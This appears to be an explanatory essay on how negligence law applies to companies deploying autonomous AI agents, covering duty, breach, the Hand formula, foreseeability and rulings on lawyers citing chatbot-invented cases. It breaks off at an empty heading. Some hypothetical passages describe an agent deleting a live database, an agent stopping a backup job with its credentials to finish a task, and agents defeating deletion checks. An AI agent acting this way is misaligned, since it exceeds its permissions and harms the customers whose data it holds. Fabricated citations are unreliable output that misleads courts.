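# The standard of care for companies that deploy capable autonomous AI systems, and how a company could show it met that standard

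## What does negligence law ask of a company that uses an autonomous system?

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong (other than a broken contract) for which the person harmed can sue for compensation. It covers unintended harm that someone could have avoided by taking reasonable care. The *standard of care* is the level of precaution that a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. A defendant who falls below it may have to pay for the harm that results.

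Judges developed these rules in cases about things such as barges, gasoline and loaded guns, and now face companies that delegate work to AI systems acting largely on their own. Many lawyers expect the existing rules to cover these companies. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) draws on discussions that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held with more than 20 members of the country's legal community. Most of them thought that contract and negligence could deal with many of the cases, though the law might need some adapting and claimants would struggle with proof. Academic writing on AI has been less favourable to negligence, and much of it prefers other regimes, such as strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with qualifications, on the ground that general-purpose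 AI models are used in so many settings that a general and flexible rule suits them better than a specialised one.

### Agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. A large language model usually plans the work and picks the next action. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as programs that query a database or send email. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it, but an agent acts directly, so the tools a company connects to it largely determine how much damage it can do when it goes wrong.

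Several companies may be involved in building and using one agent. The *developer* trains or builds the AI model. The *deployer* puts the system to work for its own purposes. The *user* is the individual who gives the agent instructions or relies on what it does. Other firms may supply the tools, or assemble the model and tools into a finished product. One company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a developer that runs its own models in its own business is also a deployer.

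Suppose a company that hosts databases for other businesses buys access to a model from a developer, connects the model to its administrative tools, and lets the resulting agent maintain its customers' databases. The hosting company is the deployer, and the engineer who assigns the agent its tasks is the user. The engineer asks the agent to free some storage space, and the agent mistakes a customer's live database for an old copy and deletes it. Nobody intended the deletion. This example is imaginary, but IMDA cites a real coding agent that deleted a company's production database (the one in live use) despite safeguards.

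The customer cannot sue the agent, because AI has no legal personality in English law, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains. Any liability therefore has to fall on a person or a company. The same is true in Singapore and the United States. The claim will be about what the hosting company did, or failed to do, before and during the agent's work.

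### Duty of care

A claimant in negligence must prove every element of the claim. The case law in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* lists three elements: a legal duty to use due care, a breach of that duty, and the breach as the "proximate or legal cause" of the injury. Lawyers often count five by dividing the third element into factual causation, scope of liability and damage.

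A negligence claim first requires a *duty of care*, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. A judge normally decides whether the duty exists. In much of the United States, it is close to a default. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* advises students to assume that a duty exists unless a special rule removes it, and California's courts make exceptions only where a statute or public policy clearly supports them. Singapore's courts are stricter and recognize a duty only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties were in a sufficiently close relationship (lawyers call this proximity), and no policy reason counts against a duty.

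The hosting company would have trouble denying that it owes a duty to its own customer, whose data it has agreed to look after, at least where the harm is of a kind that negligence law protects against. Whether it owes a duty to strangers is less clear, because a duty to everyone an agent might reach would be owed to nearly everyone in the world. IMDA's group considered a personal-assistant agent that broke into a cloud provider's servers, and some members doubted whether the firm that built the agent was close enough to the victims to owe them a duty.

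Using an agent does not by itself remove a duty that the company would otherwise owe. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* cites an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, in which a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether she reads a scan with or without AI. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, objects to letting people shed their duties "by buying a fancier computer". Selbst was writing about tools that advise a human decision-maker, a less extreme case than an agent that deletes things on its own. But if a hosting company owes care when an employee maintains the databases, it is hard to see why it should owe none when software does the same job.

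### Breach and the reasonable company

*Breach* is conduct that falls below the standard of care. Under the jury instruction in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

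The test is objective. If a reasonably careful hosting company would have done more, it does not matter that this company's engineers meant well or did their best. The company does not have to be perfect, since a careful company can still have an accident. Failing to act also counts, so the customer does not have to find an obvious mistake on the day of the deletion. An untested backup or an access right that nobody thought to remove may be enough.

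The care a reasonable company would have taken depends partly on what it controlled. IMDA's group started from control in its analysis of the personal-assistant case. The developer trains the model, so it can be expected to test it for unsafe behaviour and disclose any remaining weaknesses. The firm that builds the agent can test how reliably it follows instructions, and can restrict its access or require human approval at certain points. An ordinary user can do less, and the group was uneasy about expecting a private person to watch an agent all day. The group added that a deployer could be careless in its choice of task. On that view, the hosting company may have to justify giving an agent this job at all, as well as how it supervised the work. The group did not settle how many safeguards are enough, and a general formula is unlikely to settle it either.

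The phrase "rising standard of care" can mislead, because in one sense the standard does not rise. The clearest authority is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision in *Stewart v. Motts* (1995). Stewart was helping Motts, who ran a repair shop, start a car whose fuel tank had been disconnected. Stewart poured gasoline into the carburetor, Motts was to turn the key, and the car backfired and exploded, burning Stewart severely. Stewart lost his suit before a jury and appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jurors that gasoline calls for a "high degree of care".

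The court turned him down, holding that there is only one standard, reasonable care under the circumstances. It relied on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, under which the "standard never varies" but the care that it is reasonable to require grows in proportion to the danger. The court had used the phrase "extraordinary care" in an earlier decision about a grandfather who left a loaded handgun in an unlocked drawer, where a grandchild found it and shot another child. It now read that phrase as describing what ordinary reasonable care requires when the object is a loaded gun.

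New Mexico's jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *13-910. Ordinary care*, expresses the same idea in terms of foresight, stating that the amount of care required increases with the danger that a person should reasonably foresee. The claim that more capable agents raise the standard of care is therefore best read to mean that a careful company takes more precautions under the same legal test. This requires neither a new statute nor a novel ruling. The same test could also justify lighter precautions against deleting the wrong thing if an agent became much less likely to make that error.

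### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how danger and precaution relate in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew loosened and retied the lines of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The lines gave way soon afterwards, and six barges drifted off. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who was employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless in leaving it unattended, because carelessness would reduce what the owner could recover for the barge.

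Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

The hosting company can serve to show the arithmetic, with figures that are pure invention. Its agent does 500 tasks a year. On each task there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a destructive error, and each such error causes a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is

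500 × 1/100,000 × $5,000,000 = $25,000 a year.

Suppose a review system would cost $40,000 a year and remove 90% of the risk. It would prevent $22,500 of the $25,000 expected loss, which is less than it costs, so under the formula the company is not careless in doing without it. The same is true if the system costs $24,000, because the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent rather than with the whole expected loss.

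This result means only that the company is not careless to leave out the $40,000 review system. Better backups that cost $3,000 a year and halved the expected loss would save $12,500 a year, so leaving them out would be careless. The result also depends on the number of tasks. Each task carries an expected loss of $50, and the review system would save $45 of that, so at 889 or more tasks a year the system saves more than it costs and reasonable care includes it. The company might pass that point without noticing, just by giving a useful agent more work.

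Courts seldom calculate like this. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He weighed the danger of leaving a barge unattended in a crowded harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges in the haste of wartime, against the bargee's need to go ashore sometimes. He concluded only that it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours. California's jury instruction contains no formula, and lay people tend to give more weight to the expected loss, and less to the cost of precautions, than the formula does. A company that skipped a safeguard because it cost a few thousand dollars more than the loss it was expected to prevent would probably get little sympathy from a jury.

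P is also hard to know for agents. If an error occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 500 tasks a year would expect to wait 200 years to see one, so a clean record over one year is almost no evidence that the figure is right. The formula is still useful for organising the argument, because to apply it both sides must say which precaution they mean and roughly what it would have cost and prevented.

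### Causation and scope of liability

A careless company is liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. The usual test for *factual causation* is whether the harm would have happened even if the company had taken proper care. In the *Anna C* case, the answer differed for two parts of the same accident. If the bargee had been aboard, the men who retied the lines would have ignored any protest from him, and the barge would still have broken loose and hit the tanker. The owner therefore recovered the collision damage in full. But the bargee would have found the leak and called for help, and the tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Because his absence contributed to the sinking, the owner had to bear a third of that loss.

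The hosting company's customer faces the same kind of inquiry. If the company carelessly failed to keep a usable backup, and a backup would have restored the database within the hour, the causal link is clear. The link is harder to show if the company's only lapse was that nobody was watching the agent's activity log. If the deletion took two seconds, an attentive employee might have seen the database disappear without being able to stop it, so the lapse may have been careless without causing the loss.

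*Scope of liability*, which American courts often call proximate cause, limits liability to harms sufficiently connected to the risk that made the conduct careless. Care is needed with a database agent because it may destroy or expose data, so the cost of rebuilding lost records is clearly within the scope. If the alarm wakes the customer's manager and she crashes her car on the way to the office, the deletion is a factual cause of her injury, but a court could well hold that a road accident is not one of the risks that made the database maintenance careless. A large part of deciding both scope and duty is determining how much of the harm the company had to be able to foresee.

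### Damage, and the limit on recovery for financial loss

The last element is damage of a kind that the law compensates. This may be the most difficult of the five elements to apply to AI agents, because most of them work on computers and most of the harm they cause is loss of data or money. Negligence law developed mainly around physical injury, and courts often refuse compensation in negligence for *purely financial loss*, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. They do so partly out of concern that a single mistake can cause financial losses to a great many people, in amounts that no defendant could predict.

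English law allows recovery mainly where there is a "special relationship" in which the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, according to the law firm CMS (*UKJT consultation*). In the United States, the rules vary by state and type of case. Scholars of AI liability largely work around the problem. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues for making it easier for people hurt by autonomous agents to recover, but limits the argument to personal injury, which the law has long treated with special concern. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that broke into another firm's server to steal from it would fit that proposal well, but one that deleted the wrong database by mistake would fit it poorly, even if it caused the same financial loss.

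The hosting company's position therefore depends a good deal on who is suing. Suppose its customer, an online shop, has lost sales and must pay to rebuild its records. The shop might argue that the deleted data were its property, which would take the case outside the restriction, but that argument might fail. The shop's contract with the hosting company, including any cap on what the company must pay, will more probably decide the case. According to HSF Kramer's summary, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement suggested that in commerce the chain of contracts will often matter most, and that cases needing a negligence analysis may be rare.

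A supplier that loses orders because the shop's system is down may well recover nothing from the hosting company, however careless the company was, because the supplier has no contract with it and suffered no physical injury. If the hosting company's customer is instead a clinic, and a patient is harmed because the deleted records included a drug allergy, the claim is for bodily injury, and the restriction on purely financial loss does not apply.

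## How much of the harm must the company have been able to foresee?

The hosting company's natural defence is that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Whether that defence works depends on what the company had to be able to foresee, which differs between duty, breach and scope of liability. A company can therefore lose on foreseeability at one stage and still win on it at another.

### Three stages, and who decides at each

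To decide whether the company owed a duty of care, a judge asks, as a question of law, whether companies that act in this way put people like the claimant at risk. American states disagree about how much foresight to require at this stage. Abungu reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, partly because it depends on the facts of each case and so belongs with the jury. According to Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, Oregon's Supreme Court leaves foreseeability to the jury except in the most extreme cases, reasoning that judges are no better placed than jurors to express the community's values. Most states still treat foreseeability as relevant to duty, and some require that the defendant could have foreseen the specific harm. The disagreement matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before any jury hears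 it. Kentucky changed its approach because its judges had been doing this too readily.

The jury normally decides breach, and it looks at risk as a reasonable company would have seen it at the time. The P and L of the Hand formula are therefore foreseeable probability and foreseeable loss. Breach does not depend on the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

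The actual harm matters at the last stage, scope of liability. The jury must decide whether it was of the same general nature as the risk that the defendant should have foreseen. A judge can decide instead only if reasonable jurors could not differ. (In England, where civil juries are now rare, a judge normally decides all three issues.) Abungu lists three ways for a claim to fail at this point: an unforeseeable type of injury, an unexpected chain of events, or a victim outside the foreseeable zone of risk. The second would help the hosting company a lot, since agents often go wrong in odd ways. But in *Bunting v. Hogsett*, the case that Abungu cites for it, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

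### How the description settles the result

Any competent engineer would have foreseen the imaginary deletion if it is described in the most general terms, as an agent with delete rights destroying data.

Suppose that three weeks earlier, an engineer had renamed the shop's live database during a move, and the new name happened to end in "old". The agent checked for connections to the database during the ten minutes a night when the shop's site was down for maintenance, and found none. It therefore treated the database as a leftover copy and deleted it. No reasonable company would have foreseen that exact sequence.

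Both descriptions are true, but they lead to opposite results. Under the general description, the company should have considered the danger of data loss, which is the harm that occurred. Under the detailed description, a judge in a state that requires the specific harm to be foreseeable might find that the company had no duty. A jury given the detailed description might find the danger too remote to require a precaution, or might consider the loss a freak accident outside the scope of liability.

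The Hand formula supports using the general description, at least for breach. Suppose there are 1,000 different ways for the agent to destroy a live database by mistake, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening on a given task. Nobody could be expected to foresee any particular one, but their combined probability is 1 in 100,000 per task, the figure used earlier for the hosting company. Taking away the agent's delete rights would block all 1,000, so it makes sense to weigh the cost of doing so against the combined probability rather than the probability of only one.

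Lawyers have long known about this problem. *Foreseeability Conventions* recounts the torts scholar Clarence Morris's view that, outside the most typical and the most freakish cases, foreseeability depends on how the court describes the facts, and that there is no authoritative guide to describing them. The paper argues that courts cope by adopting conventions. Some fix how much detail to include, and others settle a whole class of claims by rule. The *Kinsman Transit* litigation arose after a badly moored ship broke loose on the Buffalo River in 1959 and struck another ship and then a drawbridge. The wreckage dammed the river and flooded property for miles. Judge Henry Friendly asked only whether the flooded owners were foreseeable victims, and declined to require that the damage come about in a foreseeable manner. Another panel of the same court later rejected claims for purely financial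 loss by rule, without having to decide what was foreseeable. No convention has yet formed for AI agents, and the most likely models are the older cases about dangerous things that misbehave.

### *Hughes v Lord Advocate*

The best known of these in British law is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp and explored the hole. After they had climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, sending flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

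The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, counsel for the Post Office accepted that the workmen might have foreseen minor burns but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind.

All five Lords found for the boy. Lord Reid said that the lamp was a "known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. A defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable, and more severe burns are not a different kind of damage. Lord Guest thought the explosion was one way in which a paraffin lamp could burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the narrow description would let a boy recover if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not if it exploded in his face.

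The agent can be compared to the lamp. The hosting company knew that the agent could delete databases, and the misleading name and the badly timed check are details of how it came to delete the wrong one. Lord Guest's account of the danger also fits this comparison. He accepted that a paraffin lamp left in the open might not be dangerous even to children, and found the danger in the combination of lamp, tent and manhole. Similarly, a language model with no tools may be harmless to a customer's data until a company gives it delete rights over live databases.

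Lord Reid took a limit on this decision from an earlier case about children scalded by a tea urn. If the ceiling had fallen and knocked over the urn, the owners of the building would not have been liable merely because their manageress had failed to move the children away, since the falling ceiling would have been the cause. Likewise, if a faulty disk had wiped the shop's database while the agent was working elsewhere on the system, the company would not be liable merely because it had carelessly given the agent delete rights.

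### Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts

Many American courts reach similar results by a different test. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third), the newer edition of the summary that the court used in *Stewart v. Motts*, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct tortious. Reynolds and Scales (2010), in *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, urged defence lawyers to learn it. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's nine-year-old daughter, and she drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because he was careless in creating the risk that she might shoot someone, and her injury did not result from that risk.

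The test can help the hosting company. Suppose the company carelessly gave the agent delete rights. The agent deleted nothing, but its search for things to delete slowed the shop's site for an afternoon and cost the shop sales. Granting those rights was careless because of the risk of data loss, so the lost sales seem to fall outside that risk, like the broken toe. But the shop could describe the risk as disruption to its business, and then the lost sales seem to fall within it. Section 29 does not settle how broadly to describe the risk. The Restatement's commentary states that "no rule can be provided" about the right level of generality and leaves the contested cases to the jury's common sense.

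In *Hill ex rel. Hill v. Damm* (2011), the Court of Appeals of Iowa considered how broadly to describe the risk that a bus company should have guarded against. A mother had her 13-year-old daughter's bus stop changed because a neighbour had sexually abused the girl. A driver let her off at the old stop, near the man's business, and he had her killed. The trial judge ended the parents' case against the bus company before it reached the jury, reasoning that the company had to guard only against further sexual abuse and that murder was a different type of danger. The appeal court disagreed, holding that a jury could reasonably describe the risk as physical harm from contact with this man and should have had the chance to do so. The judges added that the Restatement's provisions seemed very unclear.

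Much of their reasoning rested on what the company's staff knew. A dispatcher knew there was some type of danger and had instructions to call the police if the girl boarded the wrong bus. Another driver, on hearing that the girl was getting off, said the man would kill her. Such knowledge can make harm foreseeable even when it is described in detail. If one of the hosting company's engineers had written that the agent kept mistaking renamed databases for old copies, the company could no longer claim that the chain of events was a surprise.

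### Where scholars would relax the test

Writers on AI liability mostly prefer the general description, but they disagree about why and where to apply it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law is nearly enough. Negligence requires only that a *category* of harm be foreseeable, and anyone who uses an AI system can foresee that it will sometimes make errors and roughly what those errors could damage. Herbosch concedes that this may change as agents become more autonomous. The argument relies partly on existing systems performing limited tasks with readily identifiable harms, which describes a tool for reading medical scans better than an agent that can work across a company's whole network. A deployer can partly restore those conditions by limiting the agent's permissions, meaning the data, credentials, tools and actions it is given. If an agent can reach only one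 set of databases, the company can list the few ways it could do harm.

According to Abungu's summary, Gabriel Weil considers some AI failures fairly predictable but thinks that malicious misuse and complex alignment failures (where a system behaves in ways people did not intend) leave real uncertainty. Weil would have courts interpret foreseeability broadly when deciding proximate cause, and hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

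Abungu would intervene earlier, at the duty stage, for a moral reason. Developers gained from the choices that made their systems unpredictable, Abungu argues, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence against someone a system has injured. This answers a familiar argument that AI systems are opaque and act on their own, so even the people who build them, let alone a reasonable person, cannot foresee what they will do. Abungu replies that opacity and autonomy result from developers' "abstraction choices". Engineers abstract when they define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related, as when they define a coffee machine by water, beans and coffee, without regard to where the beans come from. Developers of large AI models define their problem as one of mathematical performance and let training find whatever rules perform best, whether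 or not anyone can understand those rules. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own strategy for earning it. They could have chosen simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but usually did not because these are less accurate or harder to scale.

Abungu considers three replies. The first is that opacity is intrinsic to such systems. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could still set the problem's scope with more attention to known risks. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making models interpretable. Abungu sees this as fixing the problem afterward, with performance still the higher priority. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way. Abungu's rejection of this reply has strong legal support, since courts have often held that an industry's common practice was itself careless.

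The argument's weak point is its alternative, since a decision tree cannot do an agent's job. Abungu accepts that the design choices that make agents opaque are also the reason they work, so choosing an opaque design is close to choosing to build agents at all. That is a good reason to make developers bear more of the cost of accidents, but it does less to show that any particular accident was foreseeable.

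The proposal itself has three parts:

- Courts should keep the existing law where it already favours claimants, as in Oregon.
- Where judges decide duty on detailed facts, as in New York, they should instead treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent that the defendant developed. Where judges presume a duty but allow policy reasons to defeat it, as in Iowa and Nebraska, only extraordinary reasons such as national security should do so.
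- Breach and proximate cause should stay as they are, with juries examining the facts closely.

Abungu gives the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who dies. Under a duty test that depends heavily on the facts of the case, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under the proposal, the patient's estate would get past the duty stage but would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the death was within the scope of liability.

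The proposal is deliberately limited to claims against developers, under US law, for personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. Abungu relies on these limits to answer the objections that the proposal would unsettle negligence law or discourage useful innovation.

Abungu may be too confident in the later stages. Abungu would leave proximate cause alone on the ground that juries already treat both sides fairly there, but in *Hill* a trial judge used a narrow description at that stage to keep the case from the jury, and the parents had to appeal to undo it. Weil's proposal, unlike Abungu's, addresses that danger.

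### Whether the argument reaches a deployer

As written, Abungu's proposal does not cover the hosting company, because the company did not develop the model and its customer lost data rather than being injured. The clinic's patient was injured, but could use the proposal only against the developer.

Half of the reasoning carries over to the hosting company. It did not choose the model's architecture and could not have made it transparent. But it chose an agent for work that a fixed script might have done, decided how much the agent could do unsupervised, and kept the savings. Abungu's point about giving up control applies to those decisions. Herbosch reaches much the same conclusion without the theory of abstraction. When nobody can effectively supervise an agent, the question becomes whether the company should have used it and kept using it, and a deployer that picks a more explainable agent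 is being more careful. A company that bought an agent because it needed no step-by-step instructions has a weak argument that it could not foresee what the agent would do.

The argument weakens where the deployer knew less than the developer. A model may have a flaw that its developer failed to find or disclose, in which case the deployer has a better claim to have been surprised by the harm. Herbosch would make the required care depend on how free and well informed the deployer was. A doctor who knows the limits of a simple diagnostic tool would be almost strictly liable for relying on it, while the user of something as complex as a self-driving car would face a less stringent standard.

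Relaxing the foreseeability requirement at the duty stage would also do little to help most people harmed by a deployer. The deployer already owes the shop a duty because the shop is its customer, and the supplier's claim would fail even if its loss were foreseeable, because that loss is purely financial. Disputes involving deployers will mostly be about breach and scope.

### When the category is too broad

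Defence lawyers have a good objection to all these proposals. If the category of harm is broad enough, every harm is foreseeable and the test excludes nothing. It is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent that does not involve misuse, misalignment or malfunction. Abungu can accept this at the duty stage, because courts can still reject claims at the later stages. But if courts also followed Weil and considered only the general risk when deciding proximate cause, foreseeability would exclude few claims at either stage, and liability would depend almost entirely on breach.

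That would fit poorly with the purpose of the limit. The US Supreme Court said in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, that proximate cause serves to exclude consequences so loosely connected to the conduct that they are "mere fortuity". Another objection, from the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to produce extra precautions, since nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that it might still encourage general caution, such as the use of more transparent models, and that compensating victims matters too. The point about compensation is fair, but it is an argument for strict liability.

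A workable middle course is to tie the description of the harm to the precaution that the company left out, which is close to the logic of section 29. "An AI system causes harm" is too broad, because an engineer couldn't tell from it what to do. A description that includes the renamed database and the ten-minute maintenance window is too narrow, because no sensible precaution would be aimed at that sequence alone. "An agent with delete rights destroys data" points to specific precautions, such as restricting those rights and keeping backups. It also excludes harms that don't involve those rights. If the agent had emailed the shop's customer list to a stranger, the shop would have to show that the company was careless about what the agent could read and send.

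No rule requires courts to choose the description this way. Matthew van der Merwe and co-authors, whom Abungu cites, think it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury involving AI was unforeseeable. Abungu expects that different judges could reach very different conclusions about the same accident.

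## Does greater capability make surprise a weaker excuse?

Some writers on AI liability argue that an accident like the imaginary deletion should count as less of a surprise as agents become more capable. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Capable agents find ways of completing a task that their users did not plan.
2. Companies that use agents know this, or ought to, from published incidents and from system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards.
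3. Companies choose capable agents largely for this resourcefulness.
4. A company should therefore expect its agent to take unplanned routes, some of them harmful, even though it cannot predict which.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues write in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a deployer "knows or ought to know" that agents can exceed their instructions and do harm that nobody can undo, because such incidents have been published. In their view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer cannot use it to deny that the harm was foreseeable. MacKenzie, a retired American judge, similarly thinks in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that a system's partial independence "heightens the duty to anticipate" what it may do.

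Weak agents mostly do harm through incompetence, which better models reduce, but strong agents can also do harm by completing a task in a way that nobody wanted. Suppose the hosting company's agent has to free some storage, and a backup job has locked the files it is trying to remove. A weak agent gets an error message and stops. A stronger one may trace the error to the backup job, notice that its credentials allow it to stop the job, and do so, which completes the task but leaves the customer without a backup.

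The company's own documents, such as a purchasing memo that lists the agent's ability to work around obstacles as a benefit, will often prove the third step. But a company can know of a risk and still act reasonably. The agent's resourcefulness is worth money, so giving it up counts as part of the burden in the Hand formula. Replacing the agent with a fixed script might eliminate most of that benefit, while removing its permission to stop backup jobs would cost almost nothing.

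Even if all four steps are correct, they show only that the company had to consider unplanned routes. It was careless only if it then left out a precaution worth taking. Blycha and colleagues take this last step, concluding that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and let the company revoke that authority. Their firm wording calls for some caution because they are also proposing a legal and technical system to provide these measures. Whether a developer's safeguards were adequate is already at issue in the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026.

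The second step needs the most support, because a danger can be unknown one year and notorious a few years later.

### A danger that nobody knew about in 1947

The classic English case is *Roe v Minister of Health*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1954. In 1947, spinal anaesthetics left two men paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had followed a senior colleague in storing the sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, because a needle could pick up germs from the outside of an ampoule. Phenol seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and he injected the contaminated anaesthetic.

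The anaesthetist knew that phenol in the spine would be a disaster, and he inspected every ampoule for cracks. But he did not know, and competent anaesthetists in general did not know in 1947, that phenol could get into an ampoule through an invisible crack.

A strong dye in the phenol would have revealed the leak. Lord Justice Somervell remarked that this would have required nothing of the doctor "except the speaking of a sentence" to a nurse. In Hand's terms, the burden of the precaution (B) was close to zero and the loss (L) was enormous. The hospital still won, because the probability (P) that counts is what a competent anaesthetist would have estimated at the time, and for invisible cracks that was nil. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a textbook had warned against a similar practice in 1951, and that a hospital that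 carried on after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

The decision works against companies that deploy agents now. In Denning's view, one clear warning in a leading textbook was enough to make an otherwise excusable accident negligent. The first company whose agent wiped a live database might have compared itself to Dr Graham, but companies since then have had the chance to learn from that incident.

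But under *Roe*, some companies have a defence even though the capability argument seems to make them liable. Dr Graham had foreseen the general danger, phenol leaking through a crack, and had taken a precaution that competent people believed was adequate. Suppose the hosting company has a second program confirm that a database is out of use before the agent can delete it, and the agent defeats the check by a method no specialist has seen. The company foresaw the general danger and took a sensible precaution, so it has a good defence. That defence weakens with each published report of an agent getting past such a check.

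### Lawyers and invented cases, 2023 to 2026

The best record of how quickly an AI risk can become common knowledge is the series of court rulings on lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot invented. Courts sanction these lawyers, for example with fines, under procedural rules and the courts' own powers, so the rulings are not negligence judgments. But judges repeatedly have to decide whether ignorance of the technology is an excuse.

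In 2023, surprise was still at least a partial excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and cited several cases that did not exist. He testified that he had been under the "false perception" that the program could not make cases up, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The judge imposed sanctions because the lawyers kept defending the cases after their opponents questioned them. Ambrogi (2023), in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*, reports that the judge based his finding of bad faith on "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, and thought sanctions might not have been warranted if the lawyers had promptly come clean. When counsel for the lawyer and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases in their own brief and promptly corrected the error,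 the judge called it an innocent mistake, according to the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca*.

The American Bar Association and several state bars then issued guidance, mostly in 2024. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this guidance substantially weakened the defence that AI is a black box and a lawyer could not have expected it to make things up. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped it because existing rules already required accurate filings.

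The Fifth Circuit took a harder line in February 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), it listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one lawyer's brief and fined her $2,500. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks of unchecked AI drafting was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She cited a database that had by then recorded 239 American cases of lawyers relying on such drafting. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes a Tacoma lawyer who in July offered her unfamiliarity with two consumer AI tools as an excuse. The judge called her blind trust in them "unfounded" and fined her $3,000.

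Some penalties have gone well beyond fines. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from a case, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The ABA Journal reports that a man in a custody dispute over a dog lost the right to complain about fake cases in the trial court's decision. The other side had invented the cases, but he lost that right because his own lawyer had failed to object and had included them in a proposed order.

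The trend has exceptions. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that, over a dissent, only reminded a lawyer to exercise care. The Texas lawyer also made matters worse by giving evasive answers, and the Tacoma lawyer did so by submitting a "corrected" filing that still contained false citations. This makes it hard to say what penalty an honest first offender would have received in 2026.

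A lawyer's position is also simpler than a deployer's. Lawyers had to check their authorities long before AI, and the check is easy and exact because they need only look up the case. No single check is as effective for an agent with access to a company's databases.

The citation cases support one part of the capability argument. The Fifth Circuit observed that invented material gets harder to catch as models improve, and that it now often consists of false quotations from real cases. In 2023, a lawyer could have caught the problem by checking that each case existed, but by 2026 she had to open the case and look for the quotation. Restrepo and colleagues add that a long run of correct output makes people check less just before an error appears. Their evidence about real systems is weak, because it comes from a deliberately simplified mathematical model of one component of a language model,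 applied to an imaginary brief. Still, most people who have proofread a long document will recognise the problem.

### Care that rises with danger

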